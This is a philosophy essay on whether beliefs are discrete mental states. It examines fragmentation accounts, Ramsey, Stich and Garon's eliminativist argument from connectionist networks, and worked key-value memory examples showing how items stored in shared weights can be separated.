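Schwarz (2004) discusses a case that is hard to explain for any view that divides beliefs into fragments. A bad chess player knows the rules and can see the board. The rules and the position together entail that one move is better than another, yet he chooses the worse one. If people miss consequences only when the premises are in different fragments, he must have failed to combine the rules with the position. That is hard to believe, since he is looking at the board and making legal moves. Defenders of fragments could reply that he combines them only a little at a time, considering one piece and then another. But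 if they explain every missed consequence this way, the fragments will have to be very small, and some may be hardly larger than single beliefs.

### Do fragments explain anything?

In *Against fragmentation*, Norby objects that talk of fragments merely redescribes the behaviour it is supposed to explain. His example is a man called Magellan, whose beliefs about Apple Street and Banana Street are inconsistent in the same way as Lewis's. Sometimes Magellan gives directions that would be correct only if the streets were parallel, supposedly because the fragment containing the belief that they are parallel is active. But if an active fragment is just one whose beliefs he is disposed to act on, this explanation is trivial, because it means only that he acts as if the streets are parallel when he is disposed to do so.

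To avoid this result, defenders of fragments need a way to identify them that doesn't depend on the behaviour. Norby doubts that psychology provides one. There is evidence that people have separate memory systems for animals and for tools, but a cue can bring back one memory from a system without the others. A picture of an octopus may remind someone of what she knows about octopuses but not of what she believes about spiders. Suppose she believes that octopuses have eight legs and are not arachnids, and also that every creature with eight legs is an arachnid. Her beliefs are inconsistent, although they may all belong to the same memory system. Norby adds that if psychologists can discover which cues bring back which memories, they will be able to explain her behaviour without mentioning fragments. *Implicit Bias and the Fragmented Mind* makes a similar argument about people whose unreflective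 reactions conflict with their stated views. If beliefs are stored representations, the person's access to them explains the conflict.

Defenders might make the weaker claim that someone who believes P will act as if P in some circumstances. Norby replies that this is also true of people who merely go along with P. Suppose a woman says that the man with the gold tooth stole her hat. Her listener knows that the tooth isn't gold, but to keep the conversation moving he accepts the description and acts for the moment as if the tooth were gold.

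Elga and Rayo have an answer to this last point. They would ascribe a belief in P only if the whole table predicted enough of the behaviour people regard as typical of that belief, so having P in one row is not enough. The listener's table fails this standard, since he would never describe the man to the police as having a gold tooth. However, the standard also makes it less clear that Lewis believed Nassau Street ran east-west, since only some of his behaviour fitted that belief.

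Elga and Rayo answer the charge of triviality by limiting how finely a table may divide situations. The divisions should be fine enough to capture as much of the person's rational behaviour as possible, but coarse enough to give a reasonably systematic description of it. They make no claim about how the brain produces the pattern, just as ordinary decision theory does not describe how the brain realises degrees of belief.

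This is a good answer as long as the table is coarse enough to make predictions that could turn out false. If the witness has a single row for recognising the culprit, she should pick out bearded men in photographs as well as in line-ups. Lewis's theory of fragments also predicts that beliefs become active in groups. When he was on the train and thought the track ran north-south, he should also have said that Nassau Street did. Norby's point about cues threatens this prediction. If every memory has its own cues, beliefs may become active one by one, and there would be no groups to call fragments.

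### Files in memory

Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, treat fragments as real structures in memory that the mind can search separately and normally updates one at a time. They compare fragments to files, whose headings usually stand for the place where the person learned the information. For example, someone who learns the word "pusillanimous" in a café called Bar Bert files it under the café and recalls it faster when reminded of Bar Bert.

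Some of the evidence for fragmented belief shows only that people don't keep all their information in one consistent system. In an experiment by Johnson and Seifert (1994), people read thirteen messages about a warehouse fire. According to the fifth, there were cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in the room where the fire started, but the next message corrected this. After a ten-minute distraction, 90 per cent of the people who had seen the correction still mentioned these materials when they answered questions about the fire. One blamed the toxic fumes on "burning paint". Yet over 90 per cent could also recall the correction. They seem to have kept both pieces of information and used them for different questions. This counts against the view that beliefs form a single map that people redraw whenever they learn something. But the result doesn't show that there are fragments larger than one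 belief, because it could be explained equally well if beliefs were separate sentences in the mind, each recalled by its own cues.

The same is true of a study by Vul and Pashler (2008), who asked people to guess what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then asked them again either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses tended to be more accurate than either guess, and the effect was stronger after the delay. Averaging helps when the errors are partly independent. If one guess is 10 points too high and the other is 6 points too low, their average is only 2 points too high. People therefore seem to draw on different information at different times, but we can't tell from this whether they retrieve it in groups.

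An experiment by Hupbach and colleagues (2008) gives better evidence of groups. People memorised twenty everyday objects, which the experimenters had put in a distinctive setting such as a blue basket. Later they learned a second set, laid out on a table. Some first returned to the original room and talked about the earlier session. When they tried to recall the first set, they included many objects from the second, but they didn't include objects from the first set when recalling the second. The others, who learned the second set in a different room without a reminder, made fewer mistakes, and they were equally likely to confuse the sets in either direction. Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that the reminder opened the file for the first set, and that the new objects were then stored in it.

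Separate cues for each object don't seem to explain this asymmetry. If the result extends to beliefs, it answers Norby, because researchers could identify a file by where and when someone learned its contents, and then predict what she would recall together. But memorising a set of objects is very different from believing that a street runs east-west, and Bendaña and Mandelbaum describe their principles for how people open and search files as speculative.

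### Counting fragments and counting beliefs

If Lewis's account of himself is correct, he had two belief states about Princeton and could use one without the other, so the plural "belief states" is genuine. In his 1986 letter he was sure that the belief system splits somehow, and a split into fragments would fit. But neither fragment was a single belief, because each included the directions of both the street and the railway, and presumably much else about the town. If each fragment was like a map, "beliefs" is still a bogus plural for the contents of one fragment. The three beliefs Lewis reported also don't match the two fragments one to one, since the belief that the street and the railway were parallel belonged to both.

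Bendaña and Mandelbaum think that the mind often stores copies of a belief in separate fragments, and that this makes some beliefs hard to change. A dog may learn in one room that a bell means food and unlearn it in another, but salivate at the bell again when it returns to the first room. Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that people have copies of beliefs such as "I am a good person" in a great many fragments, so correcting one copy leaves the others in place.

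On their view, beliefs are separate items because they assume that each fragment contains stored representations of particular propositions, not because there are fragments. Elga and Rayo don't make this assumption, and their access tables could equally describe someone with a different map for each situation. Whether such a person has separate beliefs depends on whether she can change one belief within a fragment without changing the rest of it.

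## What everyday psychology assumes about beliefs

Most people have never wondered whether their minds work like lists, maps or atlases, but they explain one another's behaviour by single beliefs and desires every day. If nobody has separate beliefs, some of these explanations may be false, just as it is false that a witch's curse ruined the harvest. It depends on what people commit themselves to when they give such explanations. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argue that they commit themselves to a good deal. (This is William Ramsey, not the Frank Ramsey who compared beliefs to maps.)

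### Propositional modularity

Ramsey and colleagues think folk psychology treats propositional attitudes as "functionally discrete, semantically interpretable, states that play a causal role" in producing other attitudes and ultimately behaviour. They call this cluster of claims propositional modularity.

If attitudes are functionally discrete, a person can gain or lose one while keeping the rest, and one can be at work while another is idle. Something can have either of these properties without the other. Someone can replace a single bulb in a string of Christmas lights wired in series, but the bulbs all light up together or not at all. A flute can sound one note at a time, but it has no part whose removal would take away just that note.

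Attitudes are semantically interpretable if they have content, and people use that content to generalise about one another. For example, people who see a dog nearby usually come to believe that there is a dog nearby. Someone who believes that the train will be late if there is snow in the mountains, and then learns that there is snow, will usually come to believe that the train will be late. These generalisations group people by what they believe, so they work only if "believes that the train will be late" is what philosophers call a projectable description, one that lets us predict new cases from old ones. "Was born on a Tuesday" is not projectable, because observing ten people born on a Tuesday helps us predict the behaviour of an eleventh no better than observing any other ten people would.

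The remaining claim is that attitudes are causes. Lewis agrees that the whole system of beliefs and desires causes behaviour. Ramsey and colleagues make the stronger claim that ordinary people think each belief or desire can have effects of its own.

Their example of a theory that fits all this is the semantic network, a model of memory that Collins and Quillian used in the early 1970s. Each remembered proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A researcher can delete the node for "cats have paws" without changing the others. A search of the network might also finish without activating that node.

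### Henry's keys

Henry wakes from a nap and has forgotten that his car keys are in the refrigerator, but he has forgotten nothing else. Ramsey and colleagues think this makes sense to ordinary people, and infer that people believe beliefs can come and go one at a time. They accept that nobody could have this belief without knowing something about cars, keys and refrigerators. They also accept that when someone tells Henry where the keys are, he may, but need not, draw further conclusions, such as that they aren't in his jacket.

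Frances Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, doubts that anyone can lose exactly one belief. (She is not the Egan who wrote about fragments.) In her version, Henry forgets that he has unplugged the phone. He must then also have forgotten that he has unplugged something and that nobody can reach him by phone, and people ordinarily count these as different beliefs. The example of the three towns shows how large the loss can be. Someone who knows their exact order believes 32 propositions about it. If she forgets as little as possible, so that just one other order is left open, she loses half of those beliefs, the 16 that rule out that order.

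The story describes what Henry believed before and after his nap, but not how those beliefs were stored. Ramsey and colleagues could reply that he lost one stored belief and whatever followed from it, but a change in a holistic carrier could have the same effect. Suppose someone makes two holograms of Henry's kitchen with the refrigerator door open, one with the keys in view and one with a small card hiding them. The scenes are almost identical, and only the first shows where the keys are, yet the fringes on the two plates differ nearly everywhere. If Henry's memory changed from something like the first plate to something like the second, he would have forgotten where his keys were and almost nothing else.

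People pick up single facts, such as where a set of keys is, quickly and with little effort. Separate storage would explain why, since the brain would not have to rewrite its whole record for each new fact. This is a reason to think that beliefs are separate, but not that ordinary people assume they are.

### One reason at work and another idle

Alice wants to send some e-mail, which she can do from her office. She also wants to talk to her research assistant, who she believes will be there. She goes to the office. Ramsey and colleagues think that common sense allows three explanations: she went to send the e-mail, to talk to her assistant, or for both reasons. There is a fact about which explanation is true. She may have gone only to talk to her assistant, even though she would have gone to send the e-mail if she hadn't wanted to talk to him.

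Their other example concerns Inspector Clouseau. The butler claims that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service, and either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying. According to common sense, he could again have relied on one belief, the other or both. He may have known for months that the hotel was closed and still not have used that knowledge to reach his conclusion.

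Nobody in these stories gains or loses a belief or desire. The stories require that one state can be active while another that could have had the same effect is inactive. Henry's case can also illustrate this, since Ramsey and colleagues point out that he might have long believed his keys were in the refrigerator and still keep searching the bedroom.

Everyday psychology assumes that a person can have a belief or desire that plays no part in a particular action. This is better evidence that beliefs and desires are separate inner states than the fact that they can change one at a time. A hologram can also change in one respect, but all of the plate contributes to what a viewer sees, so it isn't clear what it would mean for one of the facts it records to be idle. People also care a great deal about which reason someone acted on. Suppose Alice wanted both to see her assistant and to send e-mail.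 He might be pleased to hear that she came in to see him, and less pleased to learn that she came to send e-mail and happened to run into him. He would hardly accept that there was no fact about which reason brought her in.

### Whether people leave the question open

Lewis thought that folk psychology leaves open whether beliefs are separate states. When he describes folk psychology earlier in *Reduction of Mind*, he writes that mental states cause behaviour "singly or in combination". Although this seems less neutral, it doesn't commit him to separate beliefs, because the states he has in mind include pains as well as beliefs and desires.

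Alice's case is more of a problem for Lewis. On the paraphrase he allows for a map-like mind, she went to the office because she had desires (a bogus plural) according to which, among other things, talking to her assistant was worth the trip. But she had such desires even if she went only for the e-mail. So unless Lewis adds something, his paraphrase cannot express the difference that matters to the assistant.

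Strawman, Lewis's imaginary defender of inner sentences, might stop claiming that ordinary people already believe in them and offer them as a scientific hypothesis instead. Lewis replied that "belief" is a name from folk psychology, so if Strawman leaves folk psychology behind, he can no longer support his theory with thought experiments, which only bring out what people already assume. Margolis and Laurence agree that folk psychology is not committed to a language of thought, but they think this may be a "simple omission". Before chemistry, everyday knowledge of water included nothing about hydrogen, even though water contained it. They also point out that people have repeatedly absorbed new theories into their everyday psychology, including the four humours and Freud's idea of repression.

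This is a good defence of inner sentences as a hypothesis, since a theory can leave something out without implying that it doesn't exist. But it doesn't help Ramsey and colleagues, whose argument requires that people already be committed to separate beliefs. If people have merely left the matter out, discovering that minds are map-like would add to folk psychology without contradicting it.

### Separate states without separate carriers

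Frances Egan grants that folk psychology is committed to something like propositional modularity, but denies that it makes any claim about how the brain realises the attitudes, physically or computationally. She calls this view minimalism. On her account, folk psychology consists of generalisations about what beliefs and desires do. The people who use them agree remarkably well about who believes what, without knowing what a belief is made of. She suggests it wouldn't matter to them if beliefs were made of some mysterious soul-stuff.

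Minimalism holds that something has beliefs only if its behaviour has the right kind of internal causes. Egan imagines a robot that acts just like a human being because Martian scientists are moving its limbs and mouth by remote control. We could predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs to it, but the behaviour lacks the right internal causes. Similarly, a court would not convict a man of murder if a hypnotist had directed his movements.

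Egan argues that a state can be discrete at one level of description and not at a lower one. She compares beliefs to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which has a distinct role in genetics but might correspond to nothing distinct in biochemistry. The example is unfortunate because the disease results from a change to one letter in one gene, and few biological causes are more discrete. The two holograms of Henry's kitchen illustrate her point better, because the keys are a distinct item in the scene although no distinct part of the plate records them. Egan also cites work by Forster and Saidel on a simple network with distributed storage, in which a single representation can be added or deleted.

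These examples show how a person could gain or lose one belief without that belief being a separate inner state. The Alice and Clouseau cases also require an explanation of how someone can hold a belief that is not at work on a particular occasion, and Egan says less about that. She suggests that the belief at work on a particular occasion may correspond to the system's current pattern of activity, while a standing belief depends on the system's learning history and the strengths of its connections.

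In *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, Bogdan presents Ramsey and colleagues with a dilemma. Propositional modularity might mean only that something in the brain makes it true that people have beliefs that come, go and cause things. Common sense may well imply this, but almost any theory of the brain is compatible with it. It might instead mean that the brain itself divides into states that match the beliefs. A theory of the brain could contradict this second claim, but Bogdan sees no evidence that common sense implies it.

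Bogdan argues that the way people ascribe attitudes is a poor guide to what is in the head. An observer might report that a woman saw the boat, that she saw that it was a boat, or that she saw that it was approaching. These reports differ in grammatical form and content, but nobody supposes that she needs a different kind of visual image for each. People also ascribe the belief that the sand is hot to an English speaker, a small child or a chimpanzee without assuming that their minds work alike. Introspection does not help either, because he finds little structure in his own spontaneous thinking, which he describes as a stream of half-formed ideas that sensations and memories keep interrupting.

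The boat is a good example of what Lewis suspected about beliefs, because several reports describe one rich state. But it doesn't answer the argument from the Alice example. Ramsey and colleagues could agree that grammar is a poor guide to the mind, since they argue that people assume there is a fact about which of two reasons led someone to act. Bogdan suggests that when people connect beliefs with actions, they may be extrapolating from experience without tracking causal paths in the mind. That may be true of many predictions, but the assistant who asks why Alice came already knows she is there, so he isn't predicting anything.

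### What is known about ordinary people

There is little experimental evidence on whether people assume that beliefs are separate inner states. Egan draws on attribution theory, the branch of social psychology that studies what people take to be the causes of behaviour. According to this research, people treat beliefs and desires as causes, as when they attribute an athlete's enormous efforts partly to her belief that she is the best at her sport. Egan also cites evidence that children have the concepts of belief, desire and intention by the age of six or seven. She finds no sign that children or adults have opinions about how these causes are structured.

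The research supports her claim that people regard beliefs as inner causes. It is weaker evidence that people assume nothing about whether beliefs are separate, because these psychologists were studying other questions. In the early 1990s, Bogdan remarked that nobody had systematically studied how commonsense psychology works, apart from some very recent work on animals and children. Ramsey and colleagues rely on their three stories and their own sense of what people would find natural to say. A more direct experiment would tell people about Alice, ask which desire moved her, and then ask whether they would withdraw their answer if they learned that her brain stored both desires in a single undivided state.

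Evidence about what people assume about beliefs would be hard to interpret, partly because the expression "folk psychology" is ambiguous. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994) argue in *What is folk psychology?* that it might refer to what people would say about the mind if asked, or to whatever they use to explain and predict behaviour. People can also commit themselves to things they have no opinion about. Someone who says that the lights went out because a fuse blew is committed to there being an electrical circuit, even if she has never thought about circuits. Similarly, a child's explanations might commit her to the existence of separate beliefs, even if she has no view about how minds are built. To find out whether they do, we have to ask what would make those explanations true.

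### Would she have gone anyway?

Andy Clark proposes that a particular belief can cause an action even if the belief has no carrier of its own. In *Beyond Eliminativism*, he argues that folk psychology can usefully group together physically varied mechanisms without picking out discrete states in any of them. On Clark's view, as Stich explains it in *Do True Believers Exist?*, a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Suppose a man sees a car crash and dials 999. His belief that there had been a crash was a cause, because he would not have dialled without it, but his belief that cats have fur was not, because he would have dialled anyway.

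Someone with a wholly map-like mind could pass this test. We would compare what her actual map made her do with what she would have done if she had a very similar map that left out the crash. Neither map needs a separate part that is the belief about the crash.

Stich objects that the test fails when a person has another belief that could have led them to the same conclusion. Suppose Clouseau relied only on his belief about the train. Without it, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and made the same inference. His belief about the train therefore fails the test, even though it caused his inference. Stich adds that this situation is common. The same problem arises for Alice's desires. If she would have gone to the office for either reason alone, neither desire passes Clark's test, which seems to imply that no desire of hers caused her to go.

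Clark could improve the test by describing the action more exactly. Perhaps Alice left home at two because her assistant starts work at half past. She would still have left at two if she hadn't wanted to send e-mail, but she might have gone later in the day if she hadn't wanted to see him. The time of her trip then depends only on her desire to see him. This works only where the idle reason would have produced a slightly different action. It may not help with Clouseau, because either of his beliefs could have led him to the same conclusion, perhaps at the same moment.

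### Explaining an action by a feature of the whole state

Jackson and Pettit (1990), in *In defence of folk psychology*, call folk psychology a "purely functional theory". Something satisfies it if its inner states do what beliefs and desires are supposed to do, whatever those states are otherwise like. Jackson and Pettit think we have very strong evidence that people satisfy the theory and that the Taj Mahal does not. In other work, they describe how a feature of something can explain an effect without being a further cause of it. Suppose a sealed flask of water cracks as the water boils. The impact of particular molecules breaks the glass. The temperature explains the crack without adding another impact, because water that hot was almost certain to contain some molecules moving fast enough to cause one. They call this a program explanation, since the temperature ensures the result somewhat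 as a program ensures what a computer will do.

Suppose Alice has an undivided desire state that gives talking to her assistant a value of 5 units and sending e-mail a value of 2. The effort of the trip counts for 3 units against going. Going is therefore worth 5 + 2 − 3 = 4 units more than staying at home, so she goes. If the conversation were worth nothing to her, going would be worth 2 − 3 = −1, and she would stay at home. If the e-mail were worth nothing, going would be worth 5 − 3 = 2, so she would still go.

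In this case, "she went because she wanted to see her assistant" is true even if no part of her is that desire. Her whole state caused her to go. That state gives the conversation a high value, and any other state that did so would also have sent her to the office, provided nothing else outweighed it. This high value is a feature of her state and not a second cause, so Lewis's complaint about counting disjunctive states as extra causes doesn't apply. The value her state gives to the e-mail isn't enough to ensure the trip, so it doesn't explain the trip in the same way.

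Now suppose that the e-mail is worth 5 units too. This is the case Ramsey and colleagues had in mind, where either reason would have been enough. Going is worth 7 units more than staying, and would still be worth 2 more if Alice lost either desire. Each feature ensures that she goes, so each gives a correct program explanation. It is still true that she went because she wanted to see her assistant, but it is equally true that she went because she wanted to send e-mail. Nothing in these numbers could make one desire active and the other idle. If Alice always acted on the total, the answer to her assistant's question would have to be that she went for both reasons.

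A holistic state can do better if the mind uses it selectively. Suppose a man tells the traveller that he walked from Birch to Alder in half an hour, and later from Birch to Cedar in half an hour. Her sketch map puts each of these towns 10 km from Birch, so either claim is enough to show that he is lying. She measures the distance to Alder, concludes that he is lying, and never measures the distance to Cedar. The map has no separate mark for either distance, but there is still a fact about which one she relied on, because she measured only one.

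Alice could be like the traveller. If she thinks of her assistant, decides that a conversation is worth the trip, and leaves without considering her e-mail, then she went only to see him. Her desire to send e-mail was idle in the sense that she didn't use that aspect of her desire state. She needn't have been conscious of this, as long as some process in her weighed the conversation and none weighed the e-mail. Only the episode of considering one thing has to be separate, and the mind could produce such episodes from a store that has no separate parts.

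The stories of Alice and Clouseau therefore rule out a mind that uses all its beliefs and desires at once whenever it acts, but they don't require a mind's standing beliefs to be separate items. This commits people to more than Bogdan allows, but less than Ramsey and colleagues suppose.

Ramsey and colleagues would probably object that common sense takes the long-standing belief itself to be active or idle. Ned Block and Frank Jackson had suggested to them, in some form, that a standing belief is a disposition of the whole system to respond in a certain way when the matter comes up, and they make a similar objection to this idea. A sugar lump is soluble even while it is dry. Likewise, while Clouseau is thinking about something else, he could still be disposed to say that the hotel is closed. But Ramsey and colleagues ask what it could mean, if all his dispositions depend on the same undivided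 state, to say that the one about the train helped to produce his conclusion and the one about the hotel did not.

The question is hard if Clouseau's mind goes from the butler's story to the verdict in a single step, but it has an answer if there are steps in between. He might first ask himself whether the morning train was running, and then use the answer to reach his verdict. In that case he has exercised his disposition to answer the question about the train, but not his disposition to answer the question about the hotel.

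## Distributed storage: when every element stores every item

If all of Clouseau's dispositions depend on one undivided state, it is hard to say that one disposition produced his verdict and another did not. Ramsey and colleagues built two small computer networks to show what such a state might be like. Such networks consist of simple units joined by connections, each with a strength, or weight. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one unit's influence on another is its own activation multiplied by the weight of the connection. A unit with an activation of 1 and a connection of weight 0.02 therefore contributes 0.02. The receiving unit adds up these contributions, usually along with a fixed number of its own called a bias, and the total determines how active it becomes.

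### Sixteen statements about animals

Network A has 16 input units, 4 hidden units (those between the input and the output) and 1 output unit. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network stores all its information in 68 weights and 5 biases.

A statement enters the network as a string of sixteen 0s and 1s, one for each input unit. The first eight digits stand for an animal and the last eight for something it might have. "Dogs" is 11000011 and "fur" is 00001111. Ramsey and colleagues trained the network on ten true statements, such as "Dogs have fur", and six false ones, such as "Fish have legs". They used back propagation, which compares each output with the right answer and adjusts the weights and biases to reduce the error. They stopped when the network consistently scored true statements above 0.9 and false ones below 0.1.

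The trained network also generalized to statements outside the sixteen, classifying "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

Nobody can point to the weights in the network that store "Dogs have fur", because every answer depends on many weights and almost every weight affects the answers to many statements. In *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, Stich (1994) calls this storage superposed, because the same units and weights hold what the network needs to recognise many different patterns.

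Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B in the same way, on the same sixteen statements and one more, "Fish have eggs". A semantic network would have stored the extra statement as one extra node. Network B's weights differed from Network A's in many places, and none of these differences could be identified as the new piece of knowledge.

### The argument against beliefs

Ramsey and colleagues think that if human memory works like Network A, there are no beliefs. According to Egan, they reason that the network has no separate parts that each represent one proposition, so no representation of a particular proposition can play a causal role in what it does. But folk psychology is committed to propositional modularity, which implies that particular beliefs do play such roles. So if the best models of human thinking are networks like this one, folk psychology is false.

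Networks A and B both contain the information that dogs have fur, and so would a third network that learned a few more or fewer statements. Ramsey and colleagues also argue that these networks have nothing in common that a connectionist could use in a scientific law. In everyday psychology, we can generalise about people who believe that dogs have fur, but connectionist psychology would treat them as an unrelated assortment.

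Even if folk psychology is false, beliefs could still exist. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but there were planets. Chemists, however, concluded that phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly give off, did not exist. Ramsey and colleagues know of no general rule for telling these cases apart. They think it depends on whether the new theory describes anything similar enough to what the old one described, and they find nothing in Network A that is similar enough to a belief.

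Stich soon lost confidence in this last step. Whether beliefs exist depends on whether the word "belief" refers to anything, and he came to think that our intuitions about reference give no definite answer when a theory turns out to be seriously wrong. William Lycan was willing to say that "belief" refers to some information-bearing inner state, even one with few of the properties people expect. By that standard, phlogiston may exist as well, since we could say that "phlogiston" referred to oxygen. If Stich is right and memory turns out to work like Network A, there might be no fact about whether people have beliefs.

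The argument is also conditional on human memory being like Network A. Ramsey and colleagues take no view on whether it is, and someone who is certain that people have beliefs could conclude that it isn't. (Ramsey and colleagues expected Fodor and Pylyshyn to like the argument for this reason.) Besides distributed storage, the argument requires that the hidden units not stand for anything in particular, and that the network be a model of thinking itself, not of the hardware on which a mind runs some sentence-based program.

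Critics objected that networks like these could never be serious models of human memory, because we can tell Henry once that his keys are in the refrigerator and he remembers it without retraining. Ramsey and colleagues replied that if the critics are right, the "if" part of their own conditional claim is false, which makes the whole claim true by default. The logic is correct, but we learn nothing about people from a conditional that is true only because its "if" part is false.

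*Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) offers some support for the "if" part. It argues that a conventional language of thought would require separate compartments for memory and computation, and that the brain does not keep them separate. One neural structure often takes part in many functions. This makes it plausible that the brain spreads its memories out and stores many in the same place, which is one of the relevant features of Network A.

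### Where the beliefs might be

Several critics replied that Network A does contain separate beliefs, but not where Ramsey and colleagues had looked. One version compares the network to a computer running a word processor. The computer may scatter the parts of a sentence over many memory addresses, so nobody could find it by glancing at the memory. Yet someone who knew the system could erase that sentence without changing the others. Perhaps the network's weights contain a similar hidden code.

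Ramsey and colleagues concede they can't rule this out, and that if someone found such a code, their argument would be "seriously undermined". But they think critics have to show that a hidden code is likely, not merely possible. This was a reasonable reply when nobody had an example, but it left the argument resting on an unproved claim about networks.

Other critics proposed that a belief is a pattern of activity in the hidden units. When "Dogs have fur" enters Network A, Ramsey and colleagues record activations of 21, 75, 73 and 12 in its four hidden units. Each statement produces its own pattern, so each belief could be a different pattern. Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs last longer than these patterns. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even while asleep. A network has at most one pattern at a time, and it has the pattern for "Dogs have fur"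 only when that statement is the input.

This reply is convincing, and the proposal has a further problem. "Fish have legs" also produces a pattern in the hidden units, although the network classifies it as false. Producing a pattern is therefore more like considering a statement than believing it.

Block and Jackson propose that standing beliefs are dispositions, so the belief would be Network A's disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues answer, as they do about Clouseau, that such dispositions last long enough but aren't separate, because the same weights are responsible for all of them.

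Egan points out that defenders of inner sentences also treat many idle beliefs as dispositions, and she thinks they have not explained how these beliefs come to affect thinking. This is a fair point about implicit beliefs, but it doesn't apply to Clouseau's case, because a defender of inner sentences can say that he stored one sentence about the hotel and another about the train.

Her main objection is to the inference that a proposition's representation does nothing because no separate part of the network represents that proposition. This inference assumes that a representation has to be a separate part to have effects, and Ramsey and colleagues give no argument for that. *Connectionism isn't magic* (Clapin, 1991) likewise argues that folk psychology can survive even if nobody can readily identify symbols inside the network.

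Corbi (1993), in *Classical and Connectionist Models*, thinks that Ramsey and colleagues also exaggerate how separate beliefs are in everyday psychology. A belief explains an action only against a background of other beliefs, desires and skills, and if that background changed enough, the belief's content and effects would change too. So everyday psychology needs only moderate separateness, which Corbi thinks a network can provide. On his account, one belief is active and another inactive if the pattern of connections that encodes the first is active and the second belief's pattern is not. But this assumes that each belief has its own pattern of connections, which Ramsey and colleagues deny. To answer them, a critic needs an example in which the same weights store two items that are still separate.

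In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* (1994), Forster and Saidel take Ramsey and colleagues to assume that if the connections that encode one representation are active, every other representation in the same connections must be active too. They offer a network as a counterexample, but a much simpler memory with only two weights is enough to show that the assumption is false.

### Two platforms in two weights

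Suppose that trains to Alder leave from platform 3 and trains to Birch from platform 1. A tiny network has two input units, one output unit and no bias. The activations (1, 1) ask it for the Alder platform, and (1, −1) ask for the Birch platform. Engineers call such a pattern a key, and Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, compare keys to the index of a book, which helps a reader to find information without containing it. If the two weights are (2, 1), the network gives both answers correctly:

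Alder: (1 × 2) + (1 × 1) = 3

Birch: (1 × 2) + (−1 × 1) = 1

Storing either platform requires both weights. Setting the first weight to 0 makes the answers 1 and −1, and setting the second to 0 makes both answers 2.

Yet there is a simple way to take the items apart. To store an answer, we can multiply the key by the answer, divide by the sum of the squares of the key's numbers (here 2), and add the result to the weights. For Alder this gives 3 × (1, 1) ÷ 2 = (1.5, 1.5), and for Birch it gives 1 × (1, −1) ÷ 2 = (0.5, −0.5). Together they make the weights (2, 1). To erase the Birch platform, we subtract what we added for it:

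(2, 1) − (0.5, −0.5) = (1.5, 1.5)

The network still outputs 3 for Alder but now outputs 0 for Birch, which we can take to mean no answer. It has lost exactly one item, even though both weights changed.

One item can also be idle while the network uses the other. When the input is (1, 1), the Alder part of the weights contributes 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 to the answer, and the Birch part contributes 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Both weights are active, but the answer for Alder would be the same if the Birch item were absent, which is the useful test of whether the item is idle. A critic might say that the Birch item's two halves are both at work and cancel out, but the first connection has a single weight of 2, not separate weights of 1.5 and 0.5.

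This is the kind of hidden code that Ramsey and colleagues conceded might exist. Nobody could discover it from the weights alone, because (2, 1) is also the sum of (2, 0) and (0, 1), and of any number of other pairs. To find the two items, we have to know which keys the system uses. William Ramsey went on to argue in 1997, according to an abstract on PhilArchive, that accounts of how networks think would lose nothing if we stopped regarding their weights and hidden units as representations. An account of this memory would lose something, because we use the fact that (0.5, −0.5) represents the Birch platform to work out what to subtract.

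The items separate cleanly because their keys don't overlap. We can measure the overlap by multiplying the keys number by number and adding the results, which here gives (1 × 1) + (1 × −1) = 0. Geometrically, an overlap of zero means the keys are at right angles. According to *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020), a larger memory can be free of errors if all its keys are at right angles to one another, and a new item will not disturb the old ones as long as its key is at right angles to all of theirs.

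### When keys overlap

Now suppose (1, 0) is the input for the Birch platform, and (1, 1) is still the input for Alder. The overlap is (1 × 1) + (1 × 0) = 1. If we store both answers by the same method, we add (1.5, 1.5) for Alder and (1, 0) for Birch, which gives the weights (2.5, 1.5). The network outputs 4 for Alder and 2.5 for Birch, and both are wrong. Engineers call this crosstalk, because each stored item changes the output for the other.

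Subtracting the Birch item returns the weights to (1.5, 1.5), and the answer for Alder goes from 4 to 3. So erasing one item has changed the answer for the other, in this case for the better. The network still gives 1.5 for Birch, because the Alder item also contributes to that answer.

The weights (1, 2) work better for these keys, and with them the network outputs 3 for Alder and 1 for Birch. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* credits Kohonen, who devised an early memory of this kind, with the general solution of choosing the weights that minimize the total error. We can again erase Birch alone, by subtracting (1, −1) from (1, 2) to get (0, 3). The items are still separable, but less conveniently, because we need the key for Alder as well as the key for Birch to work out what to subtract.

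If we add a third destination, we can no longer change one answer without changing another. Suppose the key for Cedar is (2, 1), the sum of the keys for Alder and Birch. Then the answer for Cedar is the sum of the other two answers, whatever the weights are. If trains to Cedar leave from platform 4, the network gives the right answer without anyone having stored it. If they leave from platform 2, no weights can give all three right answers.

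Larger memories have more room, but the limit is of the same kind. Abdulla, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *TANSAR*, prove that if each key consists of d numbers, and the average squared crosstalk is to be no more than ε², the memory can hold at most

n = d(1 + ε²)

items. With keys of 1,000 numbers, it can hold 1,000 items without crosstalk, and 1,100 if the average squared crosstalk may be as high as 0.1. They also point out that overlap is useful. Questions that mean nearly the same have similar keys, so the memory can answer a rewording of a question that someone stored. The feature that makes items hard to separate is the one that lets the memory generalise.

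### Network A again

Network A is more complicated, because the activity of its hidden units is not simply proportional to what they receive, but its inputs are related in the same way. Adding the codes for "Dogs have fur" and "Cats have paws" digit by digit gives the same total as adding the codes for "Dogs have paws" and "Cats have fur". So if someone erased "Dogs have fur" by changing the weights from the input units, the hidden units would also receive something different for at least one of the other three statements. Further changes might compensate, since the network has 73 adjustable numbers and only sixteen scores to preserve. But as with the overlapping keys, nobody could work out what to change from "Dogs have fur" alone.

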